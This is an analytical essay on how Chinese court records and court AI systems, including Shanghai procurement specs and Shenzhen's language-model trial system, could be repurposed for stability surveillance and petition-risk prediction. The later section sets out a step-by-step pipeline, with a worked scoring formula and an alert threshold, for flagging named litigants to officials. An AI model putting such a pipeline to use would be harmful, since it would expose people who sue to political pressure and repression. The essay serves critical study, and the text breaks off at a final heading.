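# Court records as infrastructure for state surveillance and political risk prediction

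## Court records, court software and the Chinese court system

A court record contains the parties' names and addresses, the claims, the evidence, the hearing transcript, the judgment, and the history of any attempt to enforce it. Courts long kept these records on paper, so anyone studying a large number of cases had to read each file. Courts in many countries have since moved their records into databases and added software, much of it now AI, that transcribes, sorts, searches and drafts so that each judge can handle more cases.

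The same data and software can help a government watch its population. People in court are already in a dispute, and some are angry at an employer, a developer or an official. A state that fears protest has reason to identify them and predict which of them will take the matter further. Doing this with court files is repurposing, or function creep, which means using data or software for a purpose other than the one that justified collecting or building it.

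Most of the evidence comes from China, where the Communist Party expects the courts to help keep order and the national smart courts programme has digitised them very fast. Policy papers show intentions, patents show proposals and tenders show attempts to buy something, but only records of operation show use. Much confusion about Chinese court AI comes from mistaking one kind of evidence for another.

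### One wage dispute, from filing to enforcement

In an invented case, a decorating firm still owes Wang Jun, a plasterer, 36,000 yuan after four months' work on a Shanghai building site. Eleven workmates have the same complaint. Chinese law normally sends a labour dispute to an arbitration commission first. The commission awards Wang 28,000 yuan, neither side accepts the award, and both go to court.

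A procurement document, 上海市高级人民法院's *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*, gives an unusually detailed picture of what a Chinese court might now collect from someone. In it, the Shanghai High People's Court asked suppliers for a case-handling system to cover every court in the city. The document cites a Party paper of February 2025, so it dates from then or later. The steps below describe what the court wanted to buy, which may not have been built as specified.

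At filing, Wang's entry has fields for his name, sex, ethnicity, date of birth, identity number, address, telephone number and the number of cases he has been in. The firm's entry has its registration code and its legal representative's name and telephone number. Both sides have sued over the same arbitration award, so a filing agent (a program that carries out a series of steps by itself) matches the two suits, proposes hearing them together and drafts the order. The court may try mediation first, and the mediation gets its own entry. According to China Daily's *IT enhances accuracy, convenience in Chinese courts*, one platform linked 10,100 courts to 229,600 village committees, neighbourhood committees and mediation bodies by December 2024.

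Next the court has to serve papers on the firm, whose owner does not answer. If the court gets no receipt for a text message within two hours, the software looks for other numbers that worked in earlier cases or are held by telephone companies or the city's data centre. If that fails, the court tries the post and finally a public notice. The software saves any contact details that work, which gives the court a tested list of ways to reach people.

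Wang hands in his contract, photographs of the attendance sheet, bank statements and messages from the site's chat group. Two workmates sign statements, so the file holds the names and words of people who are not parties to the case. The hearing adds a recording, a transcript, signatures and fingerprints, and an attendance entry that the system produces by checking the courthouse visitor log against the list of parties. Based on this material, the court finds in its judgment that the firm employed Wang from March to June, paid him for part of that period, and owes him 30,000 yuan.

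When the firm does not pay, Wang applies for enforcement. The software searches for the firm's assets through a national interface, repeats the search at intervals if the judge agrees, and prepares the paperwork for seizing what it finds. The court can restrict the owner's spending and list the firm as a defaulter. If the search finds nothing, the court closes that round of enforcement, but the firm still owes the debt. The record now shows that Wang won his case but has not been paid, and it includes his address, his telephone number and some workmates in the same position.

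Wang supplied only part of this. The Shanghai court also wanted a "party graph" that would draw on the city's data centre for residents' registration, family relations and residence permits. It wanted a warning to appear if a party had petitioned before.

### What the software does for judges

Chinese courts accepted 37.486 million trial and enforcement matters in 2025, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report* (2026). With this caseload, judges benefit from anything that saves reading time.

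The rest of the system depends on turning prose into database fields. Wang might write in his complaint that his boss promised the money at Spring Festival and then stopped picking up his phone. A database can store that sentence but cannot do calculations with it. In the process that the Shanghai court specified, character recognition turns scanned pages into text, and a large language model (a program trained on huge quantities of text to produce and analyse language) picks out the elements that matter for that type of case. Each element is linked to the passage it came from, so the judge can check the entry, correct it and lock it. The model does the same for the written complaint, Wang's statements at the hearing and any later amendment, and lines them up to show how his claim changed. The result is a record with an employer, a start date, an end date, a sum and a broken promise. A program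 can then count, sort and match Wang's case against millions of others.

The simplest use is sorting cases. Chinese procedure lets a single judge hear a straightforward case through a shortened process, and a wage claim with a written contract and an agreed sum suits that process better than one with no contract and twelve claimants. China Justice Observer's *Big Data, AI and China's Justice* (2019) reports that Gao Guibin, an executive at iFlyTek, told a 2019 seminar that AI should handle the routine 80 percent of a court's workload and leave the rest to people. The figure is a vendor's estimate, as iFlyTek is a voice-recognition company that became a major supplier to the courts, but Chinese courts have pursued that division of labour.

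iFlyTek's own way in was transcription, which turns speech into text while the hearing is still going on. The Shanghai court asked for a version that improves its accuracy by training on the case file beforehand, and for variable-speed playback so that clerks can check the result.

Similar-case search uses the fields to look for similar earlier judgments. According to *Smart Courts, Smart Justice?*, a doctoral thesis on the programme (Papagianneas, 2024), the national system, Faxin, builds a "portrait" of the incoming case from the digital file. It then sends the judge matching cases in order of authority, along with the articles of law that seem to apply. The aim is both speed and consistency, so that two judges with the same facts reach the same result. The Shanghai design gives each candidate case a score and doesn't show the judge any that score below 70 points.

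In the last step, the software drafts the judgment. It picks a template for the type of judgment and fills in the parties, claims, defences and findings from the fields, and the judge can ask for a paragraph to be rewritten. China Daily reported that 655 judges in Suzhou used such an assistant on 132,000 cases, and that in most of those cases reading and drafting took about half the usual time.

### Courts, prosecutors, police and the Party

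China's courts have four levels, from basic courts through intermediate and high courts to the Supreme People's Court in Beijing, which hears some cases and issues rules and plans for all the others. Prosecutors work in a parallel hierarchy, the procuratorates, which bring criminal charges and supervise the courts. The police, or public security organs, investigate crime and keep the population register. The Communist Party's political-legal committees, which exist at each level of government down to the county, sit above all three. They coordinate police, prosecutors and courts, and are responsible for public order as well as law.

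Papagianneas describes the relation among the three as cooperation rather than checks and balances, with the courts weaker than the police. Court software now follows the same pattern. In a separate tender, *上海“数字政法”（法院配套）子系统建设项目采购需求*, Shanghai's courts asked for a channel for exchanging case files between their criminal case system and the political-legal committee's central hub. The tender concerns criminal cases, so the channel would not carry Wang's civil claim.

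Chinese judges therefore have two roles that are in tension. They settle private disputes by law, and they belong to a political institution that has to help maintain stability. Court leaders can intervene in a judge's case through a procedure for "trial oversight and management", and reforms over the last decade have tried to formalise that power, for instance by requiring leaders to record each intervention in the case file. Papagianneas cites a survey of courts in which leaders avoided recording their interventions. He also notes that the central practical difficulty is knowing which cases call for intervention. A system that could identify those cases would be useful to court leaders.

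The petition system (*xinfang*, literally "letters and visits") handles complaints to officials outside normal court procedure. Government departments, Party bodies and courts run offices to receive them. If Wang loses, or wins and collects nothing, he can write to the petition office or go there in person, then try the city, then Beijing. He may bring the eleven workmates. A petition gives him no legal right to a particular outcome. When one succeeds, it is because a senior official has put pressure on a junior one. Courts keep records of the petitions about them, and the Shanghai tender refers to a structured, citywide database of such petitions.

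### From online judgments to language models

Chinese court computing began before the term "smart court" was in use. In *China's Grand Design of People's Smart Courts*, George Zheng traces it to 1986, when the president of the Supreme People's Court told the national legislature of plans to use computers in court management. Nanjing's intermediate court tested an internal network in 1995.

The modern programme began in 2013 with a five-year plan and an instruction to build three public websites, known as the transparency platforms. China Judgments Online publishes decisions. China Court Trial Online broadcasts hearings. China Judicial Process Information Online, which opened in November 2014, lets litigants follow their own cases and receive documents. Zheng also lists a national database of enforcement information, which some accounts count as a fourth platform. Papagianneas reports that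 by November 2022 China Judgments Online held over 137 million decisions and China Court Trial Online had broadcast over 20 million hearings, although the courts took down many sensitive judgments from 2021. The stated aim was public trust. Papagianneas, drawing on earlier work by Björn Ahl and Daniel Sprick, thinks the judgments site did more to strengthen supervision within the court system, because it let the Supreme People's Court see what lower courts were deciding. The site also supplied the data for later court software.

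Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, introduced the term "smart court" in the court's 2016 annual report, asking courts to "leave traces throughout the trial and enforcement process". That year the court also told judges and clerks to create the electronic file as a case proceeds, whereas many had been scanning paper afterwards. Its 2017 opinion on speeding up smart courts made the programme national policy and set three goals: all business online, every stage open as the law requires, and intelligent services throughout. Hangzhou opened the first internet court that year, for disputes that arise online.

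Chinese courts adopted large language models after 2023, under Supreme People's Court opinions of December 2022 that bar AI from replacing the judge's decision. Sprick (2026), in *AI for China's Courts*, describes the Supreme People's Court's own model, which it introduced in November 2024 and trained on published judgments, a set of selected cases, the Faxin legal library, and an internal service where court staff ask questions about the law. He also quotes an official 2023 report that 98 percent of courts were using generative AI. That figure is doubtful for a technology barely a year in general use, and it probably counts older software that fills in templates. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found iFlyTek's language model in 28 courts as of October 2024. That count covers only one supplier, but it suggests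 a much slower spread.

### Shenzhen's trial system

The best-documented case is Shenzhen, the technology centre next to Hong Kong. Its intermediate court began testing a language-model system in January 2024 and launched it on 28 June. Shenzhen Government Online reported that the launch version handled common civil and commercial cases and covered 85 steps of the judicial process, and that the system had already helped with 291,000 filings.

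Hong Kong's legislature described the system in a fact sheet, 立法會秘書處's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025). The 85 steps fall into five modules. The first checks new filings against the legal conditions for accepting a case, and the second reads and structures the file. The third prepares the hearing by analysing the facts, setting out the relevant rules and outlining questions. The fourth drafts the judgment from information the judge has confirmed, and the fifth connects the others and monitors each stage. The judge has to review, amend and decide at every stage before the software goes on. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, observed the same order of work, in which the judge reaches a decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises the reasons.

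By March 2025 the system had helped judges read 170,000 case files and draft 160,000 documents. According to the fact sheet, it shortened the average case by 38 days and cut the appeal rate by 24 percent. Nobody has published a comparison with similar courts that lacked the system, so other changes, such as more mediation, could account for part of these improvements. William Zheng (2026) reported in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that, according to the court, its judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. That is about three cases every working day, which leaves little time to check the system's drafts. The system now also covers criminal and administrative cases, and courts in dozens more cities are to get it.

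Courts are delegating more work to software. *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (孟 and 刘, 2026), a guide that the Shenzhen court wrote with three research institutions, lists serving documents in bulk, entering data and answering simple queries as tasks for AI agents. It also warns that core judicial powers could gradually pass to the software.

### Case, person and place

Shenzhen's system already makes harmless predictions about contract and family disputes. Based on the type of dispute and what each side wants, it estimates how hard mediation will be and advises the mediator. Political risk prediction uses similar data to estimate how likely a case, a person or a place is to give rise to conduct the authorities see as a threat to order, such as petitioning, a strike or a riot.

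Risk prediction for a single case means estimating whether the suit will end in a petition or a crowd outside the courthouse. The case file alone may be enough to attempt this, since it gives the number of claimants, the sum in dispute, the type of case and whether enforcement failed. The people who act on the prediction mostly work in the court, where a judge might take more care or a court leader might take an interest. A false alarm takes up some of their attention and may lead the court to bend its judgment to avoid trouble.

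A prediction about a person estimates whether Wang himself will cause trouble, over this case or anything else. It requires record linkage, which means joining entries on the same person from different databases, and the national identity number makes this easy. The estimate can affect him long after the case closes, and it may reach the police. Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system, is an extreme example. According to Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025), the platform flags people as suspicious for things like using a VPN or keeping an unusual amount of fuel in a vehicle, and police have used the flags as grounds for detention.

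Forecasting unrest or crime in a place does not require people's names. Forty wage suits against building firms in one district in a month, for example, might be a warning of strikes. A labour inspector could use the same counts to find firms that do not pay their workers. The Blavatnik School reports that police in Yunnan use a language model to forecast high-risk zones and move patrols there, and gives the example of holiday theft around a shopping district. Courts also have data they could use for forecasts. In 2019 Li Jianli, a judge at the Supreme People's Court's information centre, described a national system that collects data on every case in real time, and said that the courts could use it to assess social and economic conditions as well as judges' performance.

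A program can group the same database entries by case number, identity number or address, and switching between them may take one line of code. Evidence about one kind of prediction does not transfer so easily to another. A court that scores its cases for petition risk may keep no scores on people, and a forecast that works well for districts can be useless for predicting whether a particular person will travel to Beijing to petition.

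## Stability maintenance and what rulers want to learn from courts

Stability maintenance (*weiwen*) is the work Chinese officials do to prevent, contain and end protest, petitioning and other disorder. Police, courts, township governments, petition offices and village committees all do part of it. The term has no clear limit because officials define instability loosely. *Legal Reform* (Liebman 2014) distinguishes a narrow meaning, open protest or conflict, from a broad one that includes anything officials think could lead to unrest or weaken the Party's authority. Group lawsuits and online arguments about a scandal can both fall under the broad meaning. Wang Jun, the unpaid plasterer, and his eleven workmates could become a stability problem just by suing together.

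### Why officials fear protest

During the 1980s the Party relied heavily on "strike hard" campaigns against crime, with mass arrests and hurried trials. The campaign of 1983 to 1986 may have led to 10,000 executions. The Party was also developing a quieter method, "comprehensive management of public security", which held schools, workplaces and villages responsible for their own people and tied officials' pay to targets. *The Rise of the Chinese Security State* (Wang and Minzner, 2015) uses Party directives and speeches to show how this method prevailed. The 1989 protests and the fall of communist governments in Eastern Europe persuaded the leadership that it needed a permanent system for dealing with unrest.

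In February 1991 the central authorities ordered every government down to the county level to set up a committee for this work. They also made public order a "veto" target in officials' evaluations, so an official who missed it could lose credit for everything else, including economic growth. A county leader who attracted factories and built roads could still miss promotion because villagers held a sit-in outside a ministry in Beijing.

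The stability maintenance committees drew in offices that have little to do with disorder. By 2007 the national committee had more than forty member organisations, including the central bank and the tourism agency, while the central political-legal committee had five. Stability work also burdened low-level officials. In 2013 a township deputy head in Sichuan resigned, complaining that it took up four months of every year.

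Courts lost standing in the same period. Wang and Minzner compiled the careers of provincial court presidents, chief prosecutors and police chiefs from 1978 to 2013. In the 1980s a court president was as likely as a police chief to chair the province's political-legal committee. From the early 1990s court presidents almost never held that post, and by 2005 police chiefs held it in over 40 percent of provinces. The share later fell by about half, but many police chiefs kept their rank by moving to equivalent posts in the provincial government. Rank is only an indirect measure of influence, and the data stop soon after Xi Jinping took power. Still, the timing is evidence against the popular explanation that Zhou Yongkang, the security chief from 2007 to 2012, built the system as a personal empire, because the change began some fifteen years before he took over.

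### Judges and the threat of a petition

The same kind of evaluation puts pressure on judges. Liebman reports that the authorities rank courts and judges by the number of complaints about them, and treat any complaint, justified or not, as a sign that the judge mishandled the case. If Wang Jun takes his unpaid judgment to the petition office, his complaint counts against the court, even though the debtor's account is empty and no judge could collect from it.

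Courts try hard to prevent such complaints. Some keep a fund for paying petitioners to give up. Some reopen cases they have already decided, or press the other side to pay more than the judgment requires. Courts have also sent staff to Beijing to intercept people on their way to complain and force them to go home. A judge's safest course may be to mediate rather than give judgment, because a mediated settlement protects the judge from an appeal and often includes a promise not to petition. In the 2000s courts received targets for mediating cases, and in some places they mediated more than 80 percent.

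Petitioners understand these incentives too. Liebman cites a study of people from one north-eastern municipality who had gone to Beijing to complain about the courts. Nearly half of them received something, usually cash or goods from the local court. Their neighbours could conclude that petitioning works, so each payment that ends one petition may encourage others.

Liebman calls the wider pattern China's law-stability paradox. The Party spent the 1980s and 1990s building a legal system, partly because it preferred angry citizens to sue rather than burn down government offices. In the 2000s, when protest seemed to be growing, it returned to negotiation and political pressure. Some officials had come to see rights lawyers as a threat after popular uprisings brought down governments in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Liebman gives this fear limited weight as an explanation because Chinese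 courts never became a centre of opposition. He also points out that the Party justifies its rule more by results than by procedure, so it feels bound to respond to any grievance that might spread, even when the law gives no ground for a remedy.

Liebman dates the turn away from law to the 2000s, but Wang and Minzner trace it to the 1991 rules. Both can be right if the rules took a decade to change behaviour. There is evidence that they did, since the central authorities were still complaining in 1996 that local leaders had neglected the new committees.

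These accounts describe the courts of a decade or more ago, but later research has found similar pressures. Xin He's *Pressures on Chinese Judges under Xi* stresses that the regime itself permits and even urges some kinds of influence on judges, under names such as "supervision" and "management". In *Stability justice*, Feng and Zeng studied the treatment of petitioners through published criminal judgments and interviews with judges and prosecutors. They use "stability justice" to mean the use of formal criminal procedure against ordinary people, as opposed to dissidents, to keep the peace. Papagianneas found that maintaining social stability is also one of the goals that planners of the smart courts programme attach to fairness.

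### The information problem

When a ruler punishes complaint, people who resent the government keep quiet, and the ruler cannot tell loyal citizens from frightened ones. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma. The government does not know where to make concessions or send police, and may learn of a grievance only after a crowd has formed.

Martin Dimitrov, a political scientist who compared China with communist Europe, thinks some regimes have found ways round the problem. In an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, he said that single-party communist regimes outlast every other type of dictatorship, and attributed this to the institutions they built to gather information. Longevity is weak evidence, since these regimes also controlled the army, the press and most people's jobs. His account of how the institutions work is more useful here. He distinguishes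 information that citizens volunteer, mostly in complaints, from information that the state collects whether or not they agree. His book *Dictatorship and Information* argues that any autocracy can collect information the second way, but few can get people to volunteer it, and a government needs volunteered information to notice discontent before it turns into protest.

People volunteer information only when they expect something in return. In his introduction to another interview with Dimitrov, *Martin Dimitrov on ‘Dictatorship and Information’*, Marquis (2023) says he was surprised to learn that Chinese people were petitioning less and less, even though technology had made it easier to complain. He takes the decline as a sign that the government has become less responsive. Alternatively, officials may have frightened petitioners off, or people may have moved to channels that the petition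 figures leave out. Under any of these explanations, the decline is poor evidence that the public is content.

Lawsuits avoid some of these problems. To recover his wages, Wang Jun has to file a claim with his real name, a working telephone number and proof of what happened. His employer has good reason to contest anything false, and a judge then decides which facts to accept. Anonymous tips and petitions don't go through this test. Suing also feels safer than protesting, because the law provides for it. The court therefore gets detailed, checked information about a grievance from someone who might never have spoken to the police.

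The Party leadership also has to worry about what its own officials conceal. Surveys from the late 1980s, which Wang and Minzner cite, found that police with high quotas for solving crimes often failed to record crimes. Officials have been tempted to underreport petitions too. According to Liebman, official statistics showed a dramatic fall in petitions about the courts in the later 2000s, but judges said the pressure on them had not eased. Court cases are harder to hide because each has a case number, an opposing party and usually a right of appeal. If the file goes straight into a provincial database, a county leader has little chance to alter it.

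Court files still give an incomplete picture of discontent. *The Dilemma of Stability Preservation in China* cites a survey in which people had taken fewer than 2 percent of their grievances through formal legal channels, and a report that only 0.2 percent of petitions brought redress. Both figures date from around 2004, and Chinese courts hear far more cases now. Which grievances reach court matters more than how many do. Courts have often refused to accept land disputes and other sensitive cases, and Liebman notes that officials steered victims of the Wenzhou train crash and the melamine milk scandal into quick settlements before they could sue. The grievances that worry the Party most are therefore among the least likely to leave a normal case file.

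### Courts as safety valves and as sensors

Courts under authoritarian rule can be understood as a safety valve. They give angry people a hearing and an answer, and so absorb conflict that might otherwise turn against the government. They can also be understood as sensors from which the government learns who is angry, about what and where. A court that only made trouble disappear would succeed as a safety valve but not as a sensor, which has to make trouble visible.

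Wang Jun's case shows that a court record is most useful as a warning of unrest when the court has failed to provide a remedy. If the firm pays, the court has worked as a safety valve, and its record is of little use for predicting unrest. If the firm does not pay, the grievance remains, and the court now has a record of a confirmed debt, a failed enforcement and the names of several people with the same complaint.

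Court warnings can also make the safety valve work better. Suppose a court tells the district government that a dozen builders have won their case but will probably never see the money. The district can pay them from an emergency fund and try to recover the money from the firm itself, and the builders go home for Spring Festival. Wang and Minzner find that officials under pressure about unrest often make concessions, as with the petitioners Liebman describes who came back from Beijing with money.

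The functions conflict when officials use the warning against the person who supplied it. If the police visit the builders, other workers will hear about it, and some will decide not to sue. The court then loses information as well as public trust. Judges can also make the information less useful by turning away a dangerous claim or pushing the parties into a vague settlement. A court can both defuse grievances and alert officials to them only while people who sue expect to gain more than they risk. They probably do in most contract disputes, but the expectation is much weaker in claims against a local government.

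### Pressure through relatives, informants and grid workers

Once officials know about a grievance, much of their response depends on personal ties. *Relational Repression in China* (Deng and O'Brien 2012) describes the usual steps. When a protest begins, local officials look into the activists' social connections, pick out relatives, friends or fellow villagers who might help to stop it, and send them as a team to persuade the protesters to give up. Team members who fail can lose pay or even their jobs, so a schoolteacher's salary may depend on whether her brother keeps protesting. The method works best when the tie is close and the officials have real power over the go-between, but many team members make only a token effort with people they barely know.

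O'Brien and Deng (2017), in *Preventing Protest One Person at a Time*, examine how officials apply this psychological pressure to individuals, far more quietly than riot police would. To do this, an official needs the person's name and a list of relatives and their workplaces. A civil case file contains the name and often the names of friends who signed statements. The "party graph" that the Shanghai court asked for would add family relations from the population register. Nothing in the tender indicates that the court wanted the graph for this purpose, but it would eliminate the slowest step in the process O'Brien and Deng describe.

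Minxin Pei, a political scientist writing in China Leadership Monitor, argues that China's surveillance system depends heavily on human labour, and that foreign attention to cameras and other advanced technology has left the false impression that the Party relies mainly on them. The "political security protection" branch of the police does most of the domestic political spying. The Ministry of State Security, China's intelligence service, has a smaller role, mainly monitoring ethnic minorities and people with suspected foreign connections. Secrecy makes it hard to know how large either organisation is, so Pei reconstructs his profile from open sources. The profile is still useful here because a court database adds little to political surveillance until a police officer or local official acts on an entry in it.

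The most visible of these human watchers are grid workers. Local governments divide a neighbourhood into small areas, or grids, and assign someone, usually a paid community worker, to watch each one. Grid workers use an app to report incidents as they happen, such as blocked drains or family quarrels. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese official language and media, found that companies and state institutions have filed patents for AI systems that would use these reports.

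The political model behind this is the "Fengqiao experience", named after a town in Zhejiang province where, in 1963, local cadres organised residents to watch and reform so-called class enemies on the spot instead of having the police arrest them. Mao endorsed the idea. Xi Jinping has revived it without the class struggle, and it now means settling disputes where they arise, with local people doing much of the work. China Daily's *Innovative mediation helps resolve disputes* (2026) praises one county in Shaanxi for its "menu-style" mediation, which it credits with turning hostility into harmony.

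For someone like Wang Jun, a good mediator who gets the firm to pay within a week is better than a court that rules for him and collects nothing. *Stability maintenance at the grassroots* (Benney 2013) treats the whole local apparatus as a form of conflict resolution. But the mediator may also report on the neighbourhood, and may have a target for keeping disputes out of court and petitioners out of Beijing. Fengqiao also changes what courts can know, because a quarrel settled in the village never becomes a lawsuit. The quarrel can still be recorded on a mediation platform, though often in less detail than a court would have recorded and with no opposing party to test the account.

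### AI and a divided bureaucracy

This surveillance produces a great deal of data, which is spread across many offices. The labour bureau has a record of Wang Jun's arbitration, the court has the judgment, the petition office has his letter and the police have his household registration. China's Ministry of Public Security has been trying to computerise its intelligence since the early 2000s, and had money for this. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's Adaptive Approach to the Information Counter-Revolution* puts the internal security budget for 2011 at about 625 billion yuan, more than the official military budget. But the funding did not get the offices to share their data. The political scientists Huirong Chen and Sheena Chestnut Greitens, who have studied how Chinese localities combine their information, treat this as a matter of local politics as well as technology. An office that shares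 its data loses some of its influence and may expose its own mistakes.

Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, published by the American think tank RAND on 30 November, argue that the Party is enthusiastic about AI because Xi has centralised political authority over internal security while the bureaucracy that carries out the work remains fragmented. In their account, "intelligentization", the official word for building AI into security work, gives the centre a better view of what its offices are doing without forcing them to merge. They call it a workaround rather than a restructuring, and warn that the effort to remove old weaknesses may create new ones.

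Rinaldi and Mei write about the security system as a whole, but their argument suggests why a shared platform might appeal to a political-legal committee. Taking control of the courts' work outright would mean a fight with the judges and a large reorganisation, whereas a data connection lets the committee see selected cases while the court carries on as before. This application to courts is an inference and not one of their findings.

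Chinese officials make a very different case for the same technology. In March 2026 the government promised to take the Peaceful China Initiative, the Party's programme for a safer and more stable country, to a higher level. CGTN's *Government work report* (2026) lists organised crime, online fraud and drugs among the targets. *AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), published in the state magazine Beijing Review, describes what AI contributes. Police in Wuxi use robots to direct traffic and robot dogs to inspect explosives. Fraud models check for warning signs such as repeated video calls from unknown accounts, so that police can reach victims before they lose money. An earthquake warning service covers more than 400 million people.

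Many of these uses, such as preventing telephone fraud and sending earthquake alerts, are plainly good. But Ji puts them in the same programme as predictive policing and AI-assisted arbitration, under a definition of safety that includes social stability. People can approve of earthquake alerts without approving of a list of likely petitioners, but the official case for the programme does not make this distinction.

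Ji also reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 percent in 2025 and names AI as a main reason. The national total cannot establish this, because it includes places with and without the new systems and crime might have fallen anyway. Police forces also produce the count, and in the 1980s their predecessors improved their results by leaving crimes unrecorded.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an April 2026 Journal of Democracy article by Anastasopoulos and Lian, takes a third position. It rejects the idea that AI is a "silver bullet" for autocrats and argues that the technology has weaknesses of its own. The information problem may be one of them. AI can match a petition to a lawsuit and a lawsuit to a telephone number in seconds, which removes much of the difficulty that Rinaldi and Mei describe. But it cannot recover claims that courts refused to register or complaints that people were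 too frightened to make, so a county that turned its petitioners away last year will look calm on the platform in Beijing.

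## How a court record comes to serve surveillance

After Wang Jun's petition is matched to his lawsuit, several more steps are needed before an official comes to his door. Courts have already taken some of these steps to speed up their own work. Each of the others requires someone to decide to use court data for a new purpose.

### What counts as repurposing

*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing ...". Koops noted that hundreds of publications a year use the term, but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. A system's proper activity is the job it is there to do. A transformative change is a change of kind, so extending a court's transcription software to a tenth courtroom is not transformative. The change is imperceptible when the people involved treat it as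 a small extension. It is then contestable because a change of kind should be debated, and nobody has debated it.

Koops uses this last point to separate function creep from innovation. If a government announces a new use for a database and defends it in public, people may hate the result, but it is not function creep, which happens without that scrutiny. Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) opens with a case in which a change of kind was noticed. An official committee on terrorism called it "hardly thinkable" to extend surveillance powers with such vague justifications to serious crime in general.

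Function creep is the quiet form of repurposing, which also includes changes that a government makes openly. Ordinary reuse, leaks and systems built for surveillance can look similar but are not repurposing. When the Shanghai court's software tries a telephone number from an old case to deliver papers in a new one, it is reusing data for the same job, which is reaching a party to a lawsuit. If a clerk sells Wang's address to a debt collector, that is a serious leak, but the court's system goes on doing what it did before. It would become repurposing if the court started supplying addresses to collectors as a service. Police built Xinjiang's platform to flag people, so its purpose did not change, and anyone who objects has to object to the purpose itself.

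The definition is harder to apply in China, where courts have to help keep order. In the Supreme People's Court's 2026 work report, its president, Zhang Jun, listed implementing the "responsibility system" for social stability among the year's tasks. An official could therefore defend petition warnings as part of a court's job. That would be a fair description of the courts as a whole, but individual systems have narrower purposes. Shanghai wanted its case-handling system to help judges get through their files, and Wang gave the court his telephone number so that it could reach him about his wages. Using that number for something else is still a change, whatever the court's wider mission.

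An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, objects to Koops on different grounds. It argues that definitions like his treat function creep as an exception with technical causes, when algorithmic systems are by nature able to take on new functions and normally do. This seems largely right for court data, since nothing in a table of parties, sums and dates limits who might sort it. But if function creep is normal for every algorithmic system, the term no longer helps to distinguish a court that merges two suits over one arbitration award from a court that sends names to the police.

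Four questions do that better: whether the purpose has changed, whether a different person or office receives the result, whether the unit has changed from a case to a person or a place, and whether the consequence has changed for the person whose record it is. A "yes" to any of them means that someone owes an explanation, but it does not prove that the new use is wrong. Paying Wang from an emergency fund, for example, would also be a new consequence.

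### From a complaint to an alert

Turning Wang's complaint into a warning about him takes seven technical steps, and software built to make courts more efficient already does a good part of this work.

| Step | What it means for Wang | Who has taken it |
|---|---|---|
| Extract fields from text | His complaint becomes an employer, dates and a sum | Court software, for trial work |
| Match the person | His identity number ties this case to his others | Court software, to find related suits |
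| Join other databases | The file gains his family, residence and petitions | Shanghai's courts asked for this |
| Turn entries into features | "Won, unpaid for 200 days, eleven workmates" | The data exist, but someone must choose the features |
| Attach labels | Past claimants count as "petitioned" or "did not" | Needs a new decision |
| Set a threshold | A score above some number triggers a warning | Needs a new decision |
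| Send an alert | An official learns his name | Channels exist, but a new reader needs a new decision |

Extraction begins with the information the judge needs. A stability office would want other things from the same papers, such as a line in which Wang threatens to go to Beijing. Finding such lines with older software would have required someone to build a tool, but with a language model it may take only one more sentence of instructions. The Shanghai design lets the judge check each field against the passage it came from, but the judge has no use for a field meant for another reader and could easily leave it unchecked.

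Matching by name often goes wrong. In a 1989 case, the US Supreme Court said that the FBI's criminal history files sometimes contained information about other people with similar names. The Chinese identity number prevents most of these errors. Its eighteen digits give the place where a person first registered, their date of birth, a serial number and a final check digit that catches typing errors.

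Until recently the bigger obstacle was that each region ran its own court system. The courts are now moving onto a single national platform. According to an annex to the 2026 work report, the platform can gather one party's cases from every court in the country, so that judges can coordinate related suits and spot sham ones, where the parties invent a dispute to cheat someone else. It also provides a single entry point for filing, mediation, trial, enforcement and petitions. The annex's promise to move from supervision after the event to "early warning" appears in a passage about managing trials. Still, the complete list of each person's lawsuits that the courts needed to catch fraud would also be the starting point for a profile of that person.

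Joining court records to outside databases requires a shared key, which the identity number provides, and permission from whoever holds the other data. The operation is not sinister in itself, and an office could use the same join to find poor households or angry ones. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) describes a platform in Anhui province that shares data between offices to find low-income households and get welfare payments to them.

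The entries then have to be turned into features, the inputs a program can calculate with. A court manager already wants to know how many days a case has been open, but someone assessing political risk might instead choose the sum still unpaid, the number of workmates with the same claim, and whether the claimant has petitioned before.

The purpose of court records changes when someone labels them with the outcome a program will learn to predict. To predict petitions, someone has to find out which claimants in several thousand closed cases went on to petition, and mark those cases. Courts don't need this information to decide wage claims. A program then calculates the feature weights that best separate the marked cases from the rest. A common method, logistic regression, adds the weighted features into a total *s* and converts it to a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)).

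Suppose every case starts at −4, a failed enforcement adds 1.5, each workmate with the same claim adds 0.1, and an earlier petition adds 2. These weights are invented. Wang has a failed enforcement, eleven workmates and no earlier petition, so his total is −1.4 and his estimated chance of petitioning is about 20 percent. If the firm had paid him, the estimate would be about 5 percent.

A language model makes much of this unnecessary. An official could give it Wang's file and ask how likely he is to petition, without any marked cases. The answer would come as a number, though it might be worthless. A decision that once took a project team and a training set would then take only a written question.

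The threshold for a visit depends on how the office weighs the two possible errors. If it loses *F* from a needless visit and *M* from a missed petition, it minimizes its expected loss by acting whenever *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). An official whose promotion depends on having no petitioners might count a missed petition as nineteen times worse than a needless visit, which puts the threshold at 1/20, or 5 percent. Wang's probability is far above that, and would be slightly above it even if the firm had paid him in full. The formula includes only the office's losses, although most of the harm from a needless visit falls on Wang.

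Finally, the alert must reach someone who can act on it, such as the judge, a township official or the police. These people's institutions are becoming more closely connected. Basic courts now have a presence in every county's governance centre, an office that brings local bodies together to settle disputes. According to the Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院, 2026), these courts had also linked up with 34,000 of the township-level centres by the end of September 2026, 8,286 of them in the previous three months. The stated aim is to settle disputes early and locally. The court's figures show that a route exists for passing on warnings about named litigants, but they are not evidence that it is used for this.

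### Practical obscurity

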